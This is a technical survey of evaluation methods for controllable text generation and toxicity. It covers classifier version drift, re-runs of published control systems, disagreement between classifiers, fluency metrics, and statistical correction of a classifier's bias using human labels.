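Researchers still used the test in 2026, although not always in the same form. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability from Perspective API, and finds that models tuned to follow instructions are less toxic than their base versions. But it describes toxicity probability as an average score over several outputs. Gehman and colleagues defined it as the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic output in 25, so the two papers' toxicity probabilities are not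 comparable.

In *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 of the prompts to five chat models, all of which were already old by 2026. When the models responded to toxic prompts, between 0.5% and 5.9% of their outputs counted as toxic. When they were asked to summarise the prompts instead, the rate rose for four of the five, to between 17.6% and 24.4%. Part of this increase is hard to call a failure, because the models were told not to omit or rephrase anything, and a faithful summary of an insult may well repeat it. The researchers also compared Perspective with another toxicity classifier, ToxiGenRoBERTa, on responses to these prompts. Agreement between the two classifiers, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.33, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

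Old and new Perspective scores are not comparable, because Jigsaw retrained the classifier without announcing every change. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023, the number of toxic ones fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They also rescored the outputs of a detoxification method called UDDIA, and its expected maximum toxicity dropped from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of publication. A new method can therefore appear to beat an older one simply because researchers copied the older score from a paper and scored the new method with a later version of the classifier.

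Rankings also changed when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark that adds new models over time. Scores on the main toxicity measure changed for 13 models, which moved 24 of the 37 up or down the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd. The least toxic models kept roughly the same positions.

Perspective is still running as of early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day and offers no help with moving to another tool. After that, nobody will be able to rescore old outputs or score new ones with the same classifier. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models. They have released its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. These scores provide a fixed reference for those texts,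 but they can't be used to score a new model's output.

Their review also mentions that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit the published documentation omits. In English, 501 characters is roughly 100 tokens, so researchers who used longer continuations would have left the text past that point unscored, perhaps without knowing it.

The available replacements for Perspective share some of its weaknesses. Detoxify, a widely used open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's data, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the name. *TriEval* (2026) uses a language model as the judge to avoid depending on Perspective's changing versions, but this works only if the judge's version and instructions stay fixed.

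Language models may nevertheless be closer to human opinion than classifiers are. In a study by Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, 15 people rated the toxicity of each of several hundred sentences on a scale from 1 to 7. Language-model judges differed from the human average by 0.16 points on average, whereas Perspective scored 0.82 points too low and Detoxify 1.03. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the classifiers, because Perspective's score estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, and converting it to a seven-point scale treats it as a measure of severity. The language models' ratings also varied with the scale. Changing only the scale shifted a judge's average by up to 0.93 points, and most of the instability came from a scale of −3 to 3.

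## Twelve control systems re-run under one protocol

Published control scores are hard to compare because classifier versions change and papers use different prompts, judges and settings. Lorandi and Belz tried to remove these differences by running 12 published systems themselves with the same prompts and scoring classifiers. Many scores changed, some by more than 25 points, but the two largest changes probably result from how the researchers set up the systems.

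### How the study worked

In September 2023, Lorandi and Belz searched the ACL Anthology, an online archive of papers on language processing, and found 110 that presented a new control method. Of these, 44 dealt with sentiment, topic or the use of given keywords, and only ten of those came with both code and a trained model that anyone could download. They dropped two of the ten because their topics did not match those of the others. They then added CTRL and PPLM, which most of the selected papers used as baselines, and two chat models from 2023, Falcon 40B Instruct and Llama 2 70B Chat, which they controlled with prompts. More than three quarters of the relevant systems were excluded because other researchers could not run them as published, and the rest may not be typical.

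The prompts came from four sets: the 35 openings from the Plug and Play experiment, 5,000 neutral openings from web pages, 1,571 items from a story-completion test and 625 captions. Lorandi and Belz had each system generate one text per prompt and target with each of three random seeds, the numbers that fix the random draws. Their overall averages weight each set by its size, so the web openings count for 69% of the result and the Plug and Play openings for 0.5%.

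Three classifiers scored each attribute. The sentiment classifiers were DistilBERT and T5 models trained on film reviews and a DeBERTa model trained on Yelp reviews. The topic classifiers were all trained on AG News, a collection of news articles sorted into world, sports, business, and science and technology. The control success rate is the average of the three classifiers' results.

Lorandi and Belz left one difference between the systems by keeping each one's original length limit. The limits ranged from 20 tokens for DExperts to 256 for CTRL, and the chat models had a limit of 100.

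### Old and new scores

Six of the systems had published results on one of these prompt sets, which allows eight comparisons. Each original paper used a single classifier.

| Attribute | Prompts | System | Original score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Plug and Play | Prior CTG | 99.7% | 91.59% |
| Sentiment | Plug and Play | BOLT | 80.12% | 64.92% |
| Sentiment | Plug and Play | PPLM | 78.8% | 82.22% |
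| Sentiment | Plug and Play | CAT-PAW | 52.08% | 65.24% |
| Sentiment | Neutral web openings | DExperts | 95.4% | 50.53% |
| Sentiment | Neutral web openings | DisCup | 94.31% | 92.18% |
| Topic | Plug and Play | Prior CTG | 97.8% | 89.68% |
| Topic | Plug and Play | CAT-PAW | 49.09% | 76.51% |

Five of the eight scores fell. The correlation between old and new scores was only 0.31, which is not statistically significant with so few pairs. Lorandi and Belz conclude that published scores may substantially misrepresent what the systems can do.

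That correlation depends heavily on DExperts, so it matters whether the DExperts result is sound. Without it, the other seven pairs have a correlation of 0.74, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

### Two systems that scored at chance level

DExperts steers the main model with an expert and an anti-expert, here trained on positive and negative text. If p is the main model's probability for a token, and p⁺ and p⁻ are those of the expert and the anti-expert, the new probability is proportional to

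p · (p⁺/p⁻)^α

The exponent α sets the strength of control. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) used 3.2 for positive sentiment and −3.2 for negative. Lorandi and Belz list a value of 0.0 in their appendix. At that setting the bracket equals 1 for every token, so the main model generates text without steering.

The score is consistent with the control having been switched off. The neutral openings are ones from which GPT-2 had produced 12 or 13 positive continuations out of 25, and unsteered GPT-2 scored 50.02% in the original experiment. In the re-run, the averages from the three classifiers lay between 50.3% and 50.5%. The explanation is still an inference, because Lorandi and Belz do not discuss the setting and the appendix could contain a misprint, but a misprint would leave the chance-level score unexplained. Human raters also found that DExperts worked. When systems had to turn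 a positive opening negative, raters preferred its texts to those of GPT-2, PPLM and two other systems in 62% to 78% of comparisons. The 50.53% score is therefore poor evidence against the method.

Multi CTG, a system built to control several attributes at once, also scored at chance level. Each text had to match a target that combined one of two sentiments with one of four topics. The classifiers assign every text exactly one of the eight combinations, so a system that ignores its target will be right for one target in eight, or 12.5%, no matter how much its output favors some combinations over others. Multi CTG matched the sentiment in 50.1% of its texts, the topic in 24.9% and both in 12.5%.

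The same researchers had obtained much better results from Multi CTG in an earlier study, *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques* (2024). They ran it with its developers' own code and scoring scripts on the 35 Plug and Play openings, and it scored 84.9% for sentiment and 84.5% for topic, close to the published 86.7% and 84.8%. Because those openings carry so little weight in the newer averages, the system could still work on them and fail on the rest. But a system that only struggled with unfamiliar prompts would be unlikely to score at chance level on all three measures. More probably, the requested combination never reached the model, or the texts were paired with the wrong targets. Neither error would explain why only 13.8% of the three-word sequences in its output were distinct, compared with 36.3% for Prior CTG on the same task.

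### Why other scores changed

CAT-PAW's topic score was 27 points higher in the re-run than originally reported, but the two scores probably come from different tasks. Lorandi and Belz could match CAT-PAW's topics to only one of their four categories, science and technology, where systems generally scored highest. The original score presumably covers harder topics as well.

PPLM's small rise, from 78.8% to 82.2%, is surprising because the original score came from the full method, which picked the best of ten texts, while Lorandi and Belz generated one text at a time. Steering alone had originally scored 64.4%. One possible reason for the higher score is that Lorandi and Belz put the name of the target in front of the opening, as in "positive:The potato", and removed it before scoring. GPT-2 may respond to such a label even without steering. They also used a step size of 0.1 and three steps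 per token for sentiment, whereas Dathathri and colleagues used 0.03 and ten steps. The new appendix lists the latter values under topic control, so the two settings may have been swapped.

Prior CTG learns an internal representation of each attribute and turns it into a prefix that steers GPT-2. In the 2024 re-run, Lorandi and Belz used the original scripts and classifier and got 99.3% for sentiment, close to the published 99.7%. With three classifiers and the newer protocol, the score on the same 35 openings was 91.6%. The published figure was repeatable, but only under the original conditions. The added classifiers are the most likely cause of the drop, but Lorandi and Belz do not break down these scores by classifier, so other changes in the protocol could have contributed. BOLT's fall of 15 points has no obvious cause in the listed settings.

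### Disagreement between classifiers

The ranking of the best systems depends on which classifier scores them. These are the sentiment results over all four prompt sets:

| System | DistilBERT | T5 | DeBERTa | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 92.8% | 92.8% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| DisCup | 92.9% | 92.5% | 89.1% | 91.5% |
| GeDi | 95.0% | 97.6% | 81.0% | 91.2% |
| Llama 2, instruction only | 90.6% | 92.3% | 89.3% | 90.7% |

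GeDi is the best of the four according to DistilBERT and T5 and the worst according to DeBERTa, probably because DeBERTa often misses positive texts. When Lorandi and Belz tested DeBERTa on Yelp reviews, it identified only 73% of the positive ones, although 98% of the reviews it labelled positive were positive. GeDi's negative texts scored almost perfectly. If DeBERTa labelled all of them negative, it must have labelled about 62% of GeDi's positive texts positive to reach an average of 81%.

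Combining the classifiers does not remove the problem, because the ranking depends on how they are combined. Lorandi and Belz average the three success rates, which puts GeDi third. If each text instead gets the label that at least two classifiers agree on, GeDi's score rises to 97.4% and it comes first. DistilBERT and T5 were trained on the same film reviews, so they may share mistakes and outvote DeBERTa when it is right. Lorandi and Belz had no human raters, so their study cannot show which classifier is closest to a reader's judgment. Finding out would require people to label some of the outputs, so that each classifier's error rates could be measured.

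Topic scores varied as well. PPLM got 65.9% from BERT, 68.6% from DistilBERT and 81.9% from DeBERTa.

### Easy and difficult prompts

Lorandi and Belz report higher scores on the Plug and Play openings than on the other prompts. PPLM's sentiment score was 82.2% on these openings and 73.8% overall, and CAT-PAW's topic score was 76.5%, compared with 62.0% overall. Prior CTG's sentiment score is an exception, at 91.6% on the openings and 92.6% overall. Testing only on the 35 openings will often overstate how well a method works on other short prompts.

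The new protocol still leaves out a much harder test. Besides the neutral openings, Liu and colleagues had collected 2,500 from which all 25 of GPT-2's continuations were negative. When they asked for positive text, the results were as follows, according to a single sentiment classifier:

| System | Neutral openings | Negative openings |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| PPLM | 52.7% | 8.7% |
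| GeDi | 86.0% | 26.8% |
| DExperts | 94.5% | 36.4% |

Even the best of these systems failed on most of the negative openings. Those results, in the right-hand column, would be more useful to a company whose bot must answer angry customers, but Lorandi and Belz took only the neutral openings from this collection.

### Success on two attributes at once

Papers on controlling several attributes at once usually report the average of the separate success rates. This can hide how rarely a text meets the whole request. Suppose a system is asked for two positive texts about sport, and it writes a positive text about business and a negative text about sport. The average success rate is 50%, although neither text is what the user asked for.

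Lorandi and Belz therefore also counted the texts that matched both targets, using the label that most classifiers chose:

| System | Sentiment | Topic | Average | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 85.5% | 64.9% | 75.2% | 53.9% |
| PPLM | 59.7% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 51.9% |
| Llama 2, instruction only | 87.6% | 55.7% | 71.6% | 48.4% |

Prior CTG has an average of 75.2% but satisfies both requests in only 53.9% of its texts. If s and t are the success rates for sentiment and topic, the joint rate b must lie within these limits:

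s + t − 1 ≤ b ≤ the smaller of s and t

For Prior CTG, the limits are 50.4% and 64.9%. If success on the two attributes were independent, the joint rate would be s · t, or 55.5%. All three systems in the table have joint rates within two points of their own s · t. By the same rule, a system that met each of five independent requirements 90% of the time would meet all five in only 59% of its texts.

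PPLM's figures carry the same caveat as CAT-PAW's, because Lorandi and Belz could match only one category, science and technology, to PPLM's topics. They describe PPLM as the best system on the combined task, but Prior CTG scores two points higher in their table.

The gap is even wider for keyword control. 99% of BOLT's texts contained at least one of the requested keywords, but only 26.7% contained all of them. C BART, which inserts and replaces words until the text contains the keywords, included all of them every time.

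### Perplexity and SLOR

Perplexity penalises rare words even when they fit the sentence. SLOR, the measure of fluency that Lorandi and Belz prefer, corrects for this by comparing a text's probability with how common its words are in general. For a text of n tokens,

SLOR = (ln p − ln u)/n

Here p is the probability a language model assigns to the text, and u is the product of the probabilities of the text's tokens without any context. A high SLOR means that the context makes the words much more likely.

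In one hypothetical text, every token has a probability of 1/1,000 on its own and 1/20 in context. In another, which uses rarer words, the probabilities are 1/100,000 and 1/200. The first text has a perplexity of 20 and the second 200, so the first appears more fluent. But the second is better by SLOR, scoring 6.2 to the first's 3.9, because context makes its tokens 500 times as likely and the first's only 50 times.

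The choice between perplexity and SLOR mattered most for the chat models. In the sentiment test, Falcon with a plain instruction ranked 11th of 13 entries by perplexity, with an average of 1,911, but fifth by SLOR. Among the specialised systems, the two measures agreed closely, with a correlation of −0.98, which is negative because low perplexity and high SLOR are both good. With the chat models included, the correlation was −0.07.

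Rare words may not be the whole explanation. A few odd texts can dominate an average of perplexities. If nine texts have a perplexity of 20 and one has 20,000, the average is 2,018. SLOR uses logarithms, which shrink such extremes. Averaging the logarithms of the same ten perplexities and converting back gives about 40. Liu and colleagues traced PPLM's high perplexity to occasional extreme texts, and Falcon's could have the same cause.

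SLOR does not detect repetition. CTRL had the highest score in the topic test, yet only 8.5% of its three-word sequences were distinct.

### Specialised systems against prompted models

Lorandi and Belz conclude that specialised systems consistently outperform general-purpose chat models, but their sentiment results are closer than this suggests. With only an instruction, Llama 2 scored 90.7%, two points below Prior CTG and well above four of the seven specialised systems. It ranked second when scored with DeBERTa. The specialised systems had a clear lead in the other tests. Prior CTG scored 84.3% on topic, against 55.6% for Llama 2, and C BART scored 99.7% on keywords, against 58.9%.

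In *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, Ashok and Póczos (2024) reached the opposite conclusion. They compiled ConGenBench, a collection of 17 datasets for testing control, and used part of it to compare prompting with four specialised methods: FUDGE, NeuroLogic, DExperts and Air-Decoding. The tasks included sentiment, topic, toxicity, sensationalist news, exciting story endings, irony, and word or sentence limits. For the style tasks, crowdworkers rated up to 50 texts per method from 1 to 10, with three ratings per text.

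Prompting did better than the specialised methods on most tasks. For positive sentiment, the chat version of the Mistral model scored 8.11 with a plain instruction, 7.49 with FUDGE and 7.53 with NeuroLogic. These gaps are more significant than they look on a ten-point scale, because Mistral's base version scored 7.26 with no control and continuations that the paper's first author wrote by hand scored only 8.04. Prompting was less successful with limits on length and structure, though Ashok and Póczos found that people could meet them almost perfectly.

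The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do, because the studies mostly tested different methods. The only specialised system in both is DExperts, which Lorandi and Belz probably ran without steering. Ashok and Póczos did not test Prior CTG, GeDi or DisCup, the three systems that beat Llama 2 on sentiment.

The topic test also favoured some systems. Prior CTG learned its four topics from AG News, the collection used to train all three scoring classifiers. The chat models received only an instruction to write a text with, for example, a "World" topic. In AG News, that label means international news, but the prompt did not explain this. Ashok and Póczos used the much clearer "World News" and had people judge the results.

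Poor examples may have lowered the chat models' scores further. When Lorandi and Belz added two example answers to the prompt, Llama 2's sentiment score fell from 90.7% to 82.1%. For the two sets of sentence openings, the positive example was a sentence about how the Moon's interior cooled, and the negative example described the size of a sail. Both are neutral, so a model that imitated them would fail the test.

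Ashok and Póczos asked only for positive sentiment and only for world news, so their ratings cannot show whether prompting works as well for negative text, which a chat model trained to be pleasant might produce less readily.

More recent comparisons mostly favour prompting, but they compare it with steering vectors and related methods, and they use language models as judges. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested control of sentiment, personality and language style on three chat models. Its main score, from 0 to 4, combines control with fluency and relevance. On Gemma 2 9B, prompting scored about 3.1 and the best steering method 2.56. The gap depended on how specific the request was. For a general sentiment request, such as enthusiasm, the best steering method scored 3.21, between the two prompting methods at 3.18 and 3.35. When the text had to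 contain a particular expression, such as "hooray", the best steering method scored 1.64, while prompting scored between 2.7 and 3.0.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models and also measured side effects. No steering method expressed the requested concept more strongly than prompting without causing more side effects overall. Some evidence suggests that this gap can close. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) trained a steering method to imitate a prompt's effect on a model's activations, and the method compared favourably with prompting on two of three benchmarks.

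The studies by Xu, Yang and their colleagues did not include Prior CTG, GeDi or DisCup, so they do not show how the best specialised systems would compare with a newer, well-prompted model. Specialised systems can need much less memory to run. In Lorandi and Belz's tests, Prior CTG needed 6.6 gigabytes, compared with 138 for Llama 2.

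## Ten thousand short stories: estimating control success from a fallible classifier

Lorandi and Belz found that classifiers disagreed about the same systems, but had no human labels to show which classifier was most accurate. Saaro, von Däniken and colleagues (2026), in *Do NOT Classify and Count*, collected human labels for 300 short stories and used them to measure how often three classifiers were wrong. The errors were large enough to reverse the ranking of two models. The researchers also found that even the best classifier's 9,900 ratings of a model could replace only about 100 human labels.

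### The stories and their labels

The test used 10,000 pairs of a title and a requested sentiment: 3,500 positive, 3,000 neutral and 3,500 negative. The control method was a plain instruction to write a very short story of under five sentences with that title and sentiment. Three chat models, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, each wrote one story per pair.

Saaro and colleagues drew 100 pairs at random, and two researchers in computational linguistics labelled all three models' stories for those pairs as positive, neutral or negative. A story succeeds if its label matches the request. The two annotators agreed on 257 of the 300 stories and settled the other 43 together. Three classifiers then labelled all 30,000 stories: a small pretrained one (DSS), a stronger one (LL3), and GPT-5.

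The usual next step would be to report the control success rate as the share of stories that a classifier accepts. *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification* (Forman, 2005) calls the same practice in another field "classify and count". Forman wanted to estimate quantities such as the number of news articles about terrorism each month, where only the total matters.

### How classification errors bias a count

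Let p be the true success rate. A classifier accepts a share of the real successes, its true positive rate (tpr), and also a share of the failures, its false positive rate (fpr). The share it accepts overall is

observed rate = tpr · p + fpr · (1 − p)

Suppose a classifier has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1, and the true success rate is 30%. Out of 1,000 texts, the classifier accepts 270 of the 300 successes and 70 of the 700 failures, for a total of 340. The observed success rate is therefore 34%.

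The same classifier can also err in the other direction. If 90% of the texts were successes, it would accept 810 of those 900 and 10 of the 100 failures, for an observed rate of 82%. Subtracting p from the formula gives the bias:

bias = fpr · (1 − p) − (1 − tpr) · p

The first term is the failures that the classifier counts as successes, and the second is the successes that it misses. They cancel when p equals fpr / (fpr + 1 − tpr), which is 50% in this example. The count is too high when p is below that value and too low when p is above it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same rule for language models that grade answers. In its example, a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones overstates every true rate below 75%.

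An accurate classifier can therefore still give a bad count, and a mediocre one can count well if its false positives and false negatives happen to balance. In Forman's experiments, a classifier with an F-measure (a standard classification score) of nearly 90% consistently miscounted whenever the mix of texts differed from the balanced mix in its training data.

All three classifiers understated the success of all three story-writing models. In the Plug and Play experiment, the film-review classifier instead overstated success, and by far more for unmodified GPT-2 than for full PPLM. This difference follows from the formula, because false positives inflate the measured success rate most when successes are rare.

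A second task in the Saaro study also seems to show overstatement, although the evidence is weak. Image generators had to draw a requested number of animals, and object detectors checked the results. One generator, Stable Cascade, succeeded in 5 of 100 images according to the human labels, but in about 9% to 10% of all its images according to two detectors. On the 100 labelled images, those two detectors accepted only five and four, and all but one of these were real successes. The labelled sample may simply have contained unusually few successes.

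### Undoing the bias

Anyone who knows the two error rates can solve the formula for p:

p = (observed rate − fpr) / (tpr − fpr)

For the example above, (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) recovers the true 30%. Forman calls this the adjusted count. Rogan and Gladen had already published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests.

In a real evaluation, the error rates have to come from human labels. GPT-5 accepted 74.3% of Llama 2 7B's stories. Among the labelled ones, it accepted 70 of the 80 that the annotators counted as successes and 1 of the 18 that they counted as failures. (These published counts add up to 98, not 100.) The tpr is therefore 0.875 and the fpr about 0.056, and the corrected rate is

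(0.743 − 0.056) / (0.875 − 0.056) ≈ 0.84

The human count was 80%. Part of the gap comes from the two missing stories, because 80 out of 98 is 81.6%. The rest arises because GPT-5 accepted a slightly smaller share of the labelled stories (71 of 98, or 72.4%) than of the whole set, which suggests that the labelled sample had a slightly lower success rate. Chance could easily produce both differences.

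The formula is unreliable for poor classifiers. If tpr and fpr are equal, the classifier accepts successes and failures equally often, and the denominator is zero. If they are close, dividing by a small number magnifies any error in the estimates. The corrected rate can also fall below 0% or above 100%. It would have been 103% if GPT-5 had accepted 90% of the stories. Forman replaces such results with 0% or 100%.

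### Why more outputs do not help

A classifier can rate many stories at little cost, but a larger test reduces only the sampling error. For GPT-5's count of 74.3%, the usual 95% interval would run from about 66% to 83% with 100 stories and from 73.4% to 75.2% with 10,000. Only the wider interval contains the human figure of 80%. A million stories would narrow the interval further, but it would still be centered on the same wrong value.

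Even after correction, extra outputs do little. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate, which, in the notation used here, is

[ o(1 − o)/n + (1 − p)² · fpr(1 − fpr)/m₀ + p² · tpr(1 − tpr)/m₁ ] / (tpr − fpr)²

Here o is the observed rate, n is the number of outputs that the classifier rates, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled failures and successes. For Llama 2 7B and GPT-5, the three terms in the square brackets are about 0.00002, 0.00008 and 0.00096. Only the first depends on n, and it makes up 2% of the total. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from estimating the tpr from just 80 labelled successes.

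In simulations with 1,000 outputs and a fairly poor judge, Lee and colleagues found that uncorrected 95% intervals almost never contained the true rate, except near the point where the judge's errors cancel. Corrected intervals based on 200 human labels contained it about 95% of the time.

Narrow intervals around biased values are especially dangerous when the aim is to rank systems. The table shows the probability that the first model named has the higher success rate, with raw counts above and corrected estimates below:

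| Basis | Llama 3.3 70B over Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.3 70B over Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B over Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| DSS, raw count | 0.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| LL3, raw count | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5, raw count | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| DSS, corrected | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| LL3, corrected | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5, corrected | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.68 |

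By the raw DSS count, Llama 2 7B is almost certainly better than the newer model with ten times as many parameters, but the human labels give an 85% chance that the larger model is better. The published variances imply that DSS accepted a little over 60% of both models' stories, with a gap of roughly two percentage points. With 10,000 stories from each model, the standard error of that gap is only 0.7 points, so a small difference in DSS's error rates on the two models' stories looks like conclusive evidence that one model is better. GPT-5 makes far fewer errors than DSS, but its raw count still favours Mistral over Llama 2, contrary to the human labels.

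### The Bayesian correction

The researchers did not use the simple inversion for these corrected figures. They used a Bayesian method, BCC, which von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Quantification with Minimal In-Domain Annotations*, had introduced for estimating how much of a collection of texts is hateful or offensive. Like the later study, that one relied on 100 human labels from the collection being measured. The method treats the success rate and both error rates as unknown and estimates them together:

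1. It begins with a probability distribution over the possible values of p, tpr and fpr.
2. The labelled stories narrow all three. For Llama 2 7B, 80 successes make values of p near 0.8 more probable, while GPT-5's 70 correct acceptances out of 80 favour a tpr near 0.875, and its 1 wrong acceptance out of 18 favours a low fpr.
3. For the other 9,900 stories, only the classifier's ratings are available. Every combination of p, tpr and fpr predicts a certain number of acceptances through the error formula. Combinations that predict roughly the number observed gain weight, and the others lose it.
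4. A sampling program draws many combinations in proportion to their weight. The average of the sampled values of p is the estimate, and their spread shows how uncertain it is.

The third step shows why the classifier's ratings alone are not enough to estimate the success rate. An observed rate of 74% is consistent with a success rate of 80% at one true positive rate and 88% at a slightly lower one, and only labels can distinguish the two cases.

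For Llama 2 7B with GPT-5 as the classifier, the published variance and sample-size figures imply an estimate of about 82%, with a 95% interval from roughly 77% to 88%. This interval is plus or minus 5.4 points, six times as wide as the one for the raw count. The 100 human labels alone would give plus or minus 7.8 points. The simple inversion would give the same interval width, so GPT-5's ratings would add no precision. The Bayesian method gives a narrower interval because it uses the labels both to measure the classifier's errors and as direct evidence of how often the model succeeded, while the inversion uses them only to measure the errors.

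Lee and colleagues found the same problem with the simple inversion on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. None of the seven language-model judges they examined gave a more precise estimate than using the same number of human labels directly. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough to give a more precise estimate.

### Separate error rates for each generator

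Measuring a classifier's errors once and reusing the figures for every system would save a lot of work, and it is valid if the errors depend only on whether a text succeeded. Lee and colleagues show that the correction then works even when success rates differ. But two systems can fail in different ways, and a classifier may catch one kind of failure more easily than the other.

The image task gives a clear example. The YOLO detector wrongly accepted 10 of Stable Diffusion 3.5's 39 failures but only 3 of 35 by another generator, Flux. On the labelled images, Stable Diffusion 3.5 succeeded 61 times out of 100 and YOLO accepted 66. Correcting that 66% with the error rates measured on Flux gives

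(0.66 − 0.086) / (0.862 − 0.086) ≈ 0.74

The borrowed correction increases the error from five points to 13. It would also rank Stable Diffusion 3.5 above Flux, which succeeded 65 times.

The human labels put the chance that Stable Diffusion 3.5 was the better generator in this comparison at 28%, while the raw counts from each of the three detectors put it at 100%. Correcting the counts using separately measured errors gave chances from 47% to 83%, depending on the detector. This removed the false certainty, but so few labels cannot reliably separate two systems whose success rates differ by four points.

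Shared error rates do much more damage in Fiedler (2026), *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Fiedler had Mistral Large grade two models' answers to biology questions with known solutions. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. Correction with shared error rates increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind with a 95% interval of 49 to 19 points behind, which excluded the true difference.

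The cause is the denominator, tpr − fpr. It was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, meaning the judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Dividing by such a small number magnifies any mismatch in the borrowed error rates. When Fiedler measured the errors separately for each model and applied the same inversion, the estimated difference was close to zero, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. Checking beforehand whether two models can share error rates requires labels for both, so sharing avoids much less labeling.

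### The value of a classifier's rating

Saaro and colleagues express the benefit of the ratings in human labels. They approximate the final distribution of p with a Beta distribution, a standard curve for unknown proportions. Its two parameters, α and β, add up to roughly the number of human labels that would leave the same uncertainty. Subtracting the 100 labels actually used gives the contribution of the classifier's 9,900 ratings:

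| Generator | DSS | LL3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28 | 56 | 104 |
| Llama 2 7B | 59 | 77 | 91 |
| Mistral 7B | 54 | 64 | 87 |

At best, then, GPT-5's ratings doubled the value of the human labels, and about 95 ratings were worth one label. The range was wider on the image task, where one detector's ratings of Flux were worth 270 labels. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, missed all five of Stable Cascade's labelled successes. Its ratings were worth −33 labels, so the combined estimate was less certain than one from the labels alone.

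These low values are not peculiar to the Bayesian method. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a ceiling for any unbiased method that combines a random sample of yes-or-no labels with a judge's yes-or-no ratings. However many ratings there are, they can multiply the effective number of labels by no more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the true labels. With unlimited ratings, one knows exactly how often the judge accepts a text. What remains unknown is the part of the true labels that the ratings don't predict, a share of 1 − ρ² of their variance, and only more labels can reduce it.

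For GPT-5 and Llama 2 7B, the published counts give

ρ² = (70 · 17 − 1 · 10)² / (80 · 18 · 71 · 27) ≈ 0.50

so the ceiling is about two. GPT-5's ratings could have added roughly 100 labels' worth of information, and they added 91. The Bayesian method was already getting most of what there was to get.

Dorner and colleagues also show that if the judge agrees with the true labels no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, ρ² cannot exceed one half, so the judge can at most double the effective number of true labels. This limit does not strictly apply here, because GPT-5 agreed with the annotators on 89% of Llama 2 7B's stories, which is higher than the model's success rate. The limit will matter more as control methods improve. If a system succeeds 98% of the time, even a judge that is right about 97% of its texts is subject to the limit.

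Enlarging the human sample therefore helps more than enlarging the automatic one. In the Saaro team's simulations, adding 10,000 ratings from a judge like GPT-5 to 500 human labels helped as much as adding about 480 more human labels. With a hypothetical judge that had a true positive rate of 0.94 and a false positive rate of 0.08, the equivalent number of extra human labels rose to about 800.

### Scoring without a trained classifier

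An earlier proposal tried to avoid one source of these errors, the mismatch between a classifier's training data and the texts it has to score. Ke, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *CTRLEval*, used a pretrained language model that can fill in blanks and gave it no training on sentiment or topic. To score a text for positive sentiment, the program adds a phrase such as "It was" followed by a blank, and compares how probable the model finds "good" and "bad" as the missing word:

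score = P(good) / (P(good) + P(bad))

Wording affects these probabilities, so CTRLEval combines 72 versions of the question for sentiment and 32 for topic.

Ke and colleagues tested the score on 1,320 texts of at most 80 tokens, written by four control systems from short openings, with five human ratings for each text. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.29 for sentiment and 0.52 for topic. It did better than a BERT classifier that had reached 94% accuracy on film reviews, which suggests that such accuracy figures transfer poorly. But a correlation of 0.29 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the ratings. Doing without a trained classifier removed one cause of error, but the score still makes errors that would need to be measured against human labels. GPT-5 can also label a story's sentiment without special training, and its errors would need to be measured in the same way.

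### Limits of the story test

Saaro and colleagues describe their tasks as toy tasks. The stories have fewer than five sentences, which is not much longer than the continuations in older tests, and all three models received the same kind of instruction. The error rates are therefore weak evidence about other lengths or control methods. The argument against uncorrected counts still holds, because it follows from the formula for any imperfect classifier.

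The correction also ignores errors in the human labels. The two annotators disagreed on one story in seven before discussing their labels, and a different pair might have settled those cases differently. Some of the labeling rules are also open to dispute. The annotation guidelines use a story about a woman whose car skids into a lamppost, leaving her shaken but unharmed, as an example of neutral sentiment. A classifier that labeled this story negative would be counted as wrong, though many readers would agree with the negative label.

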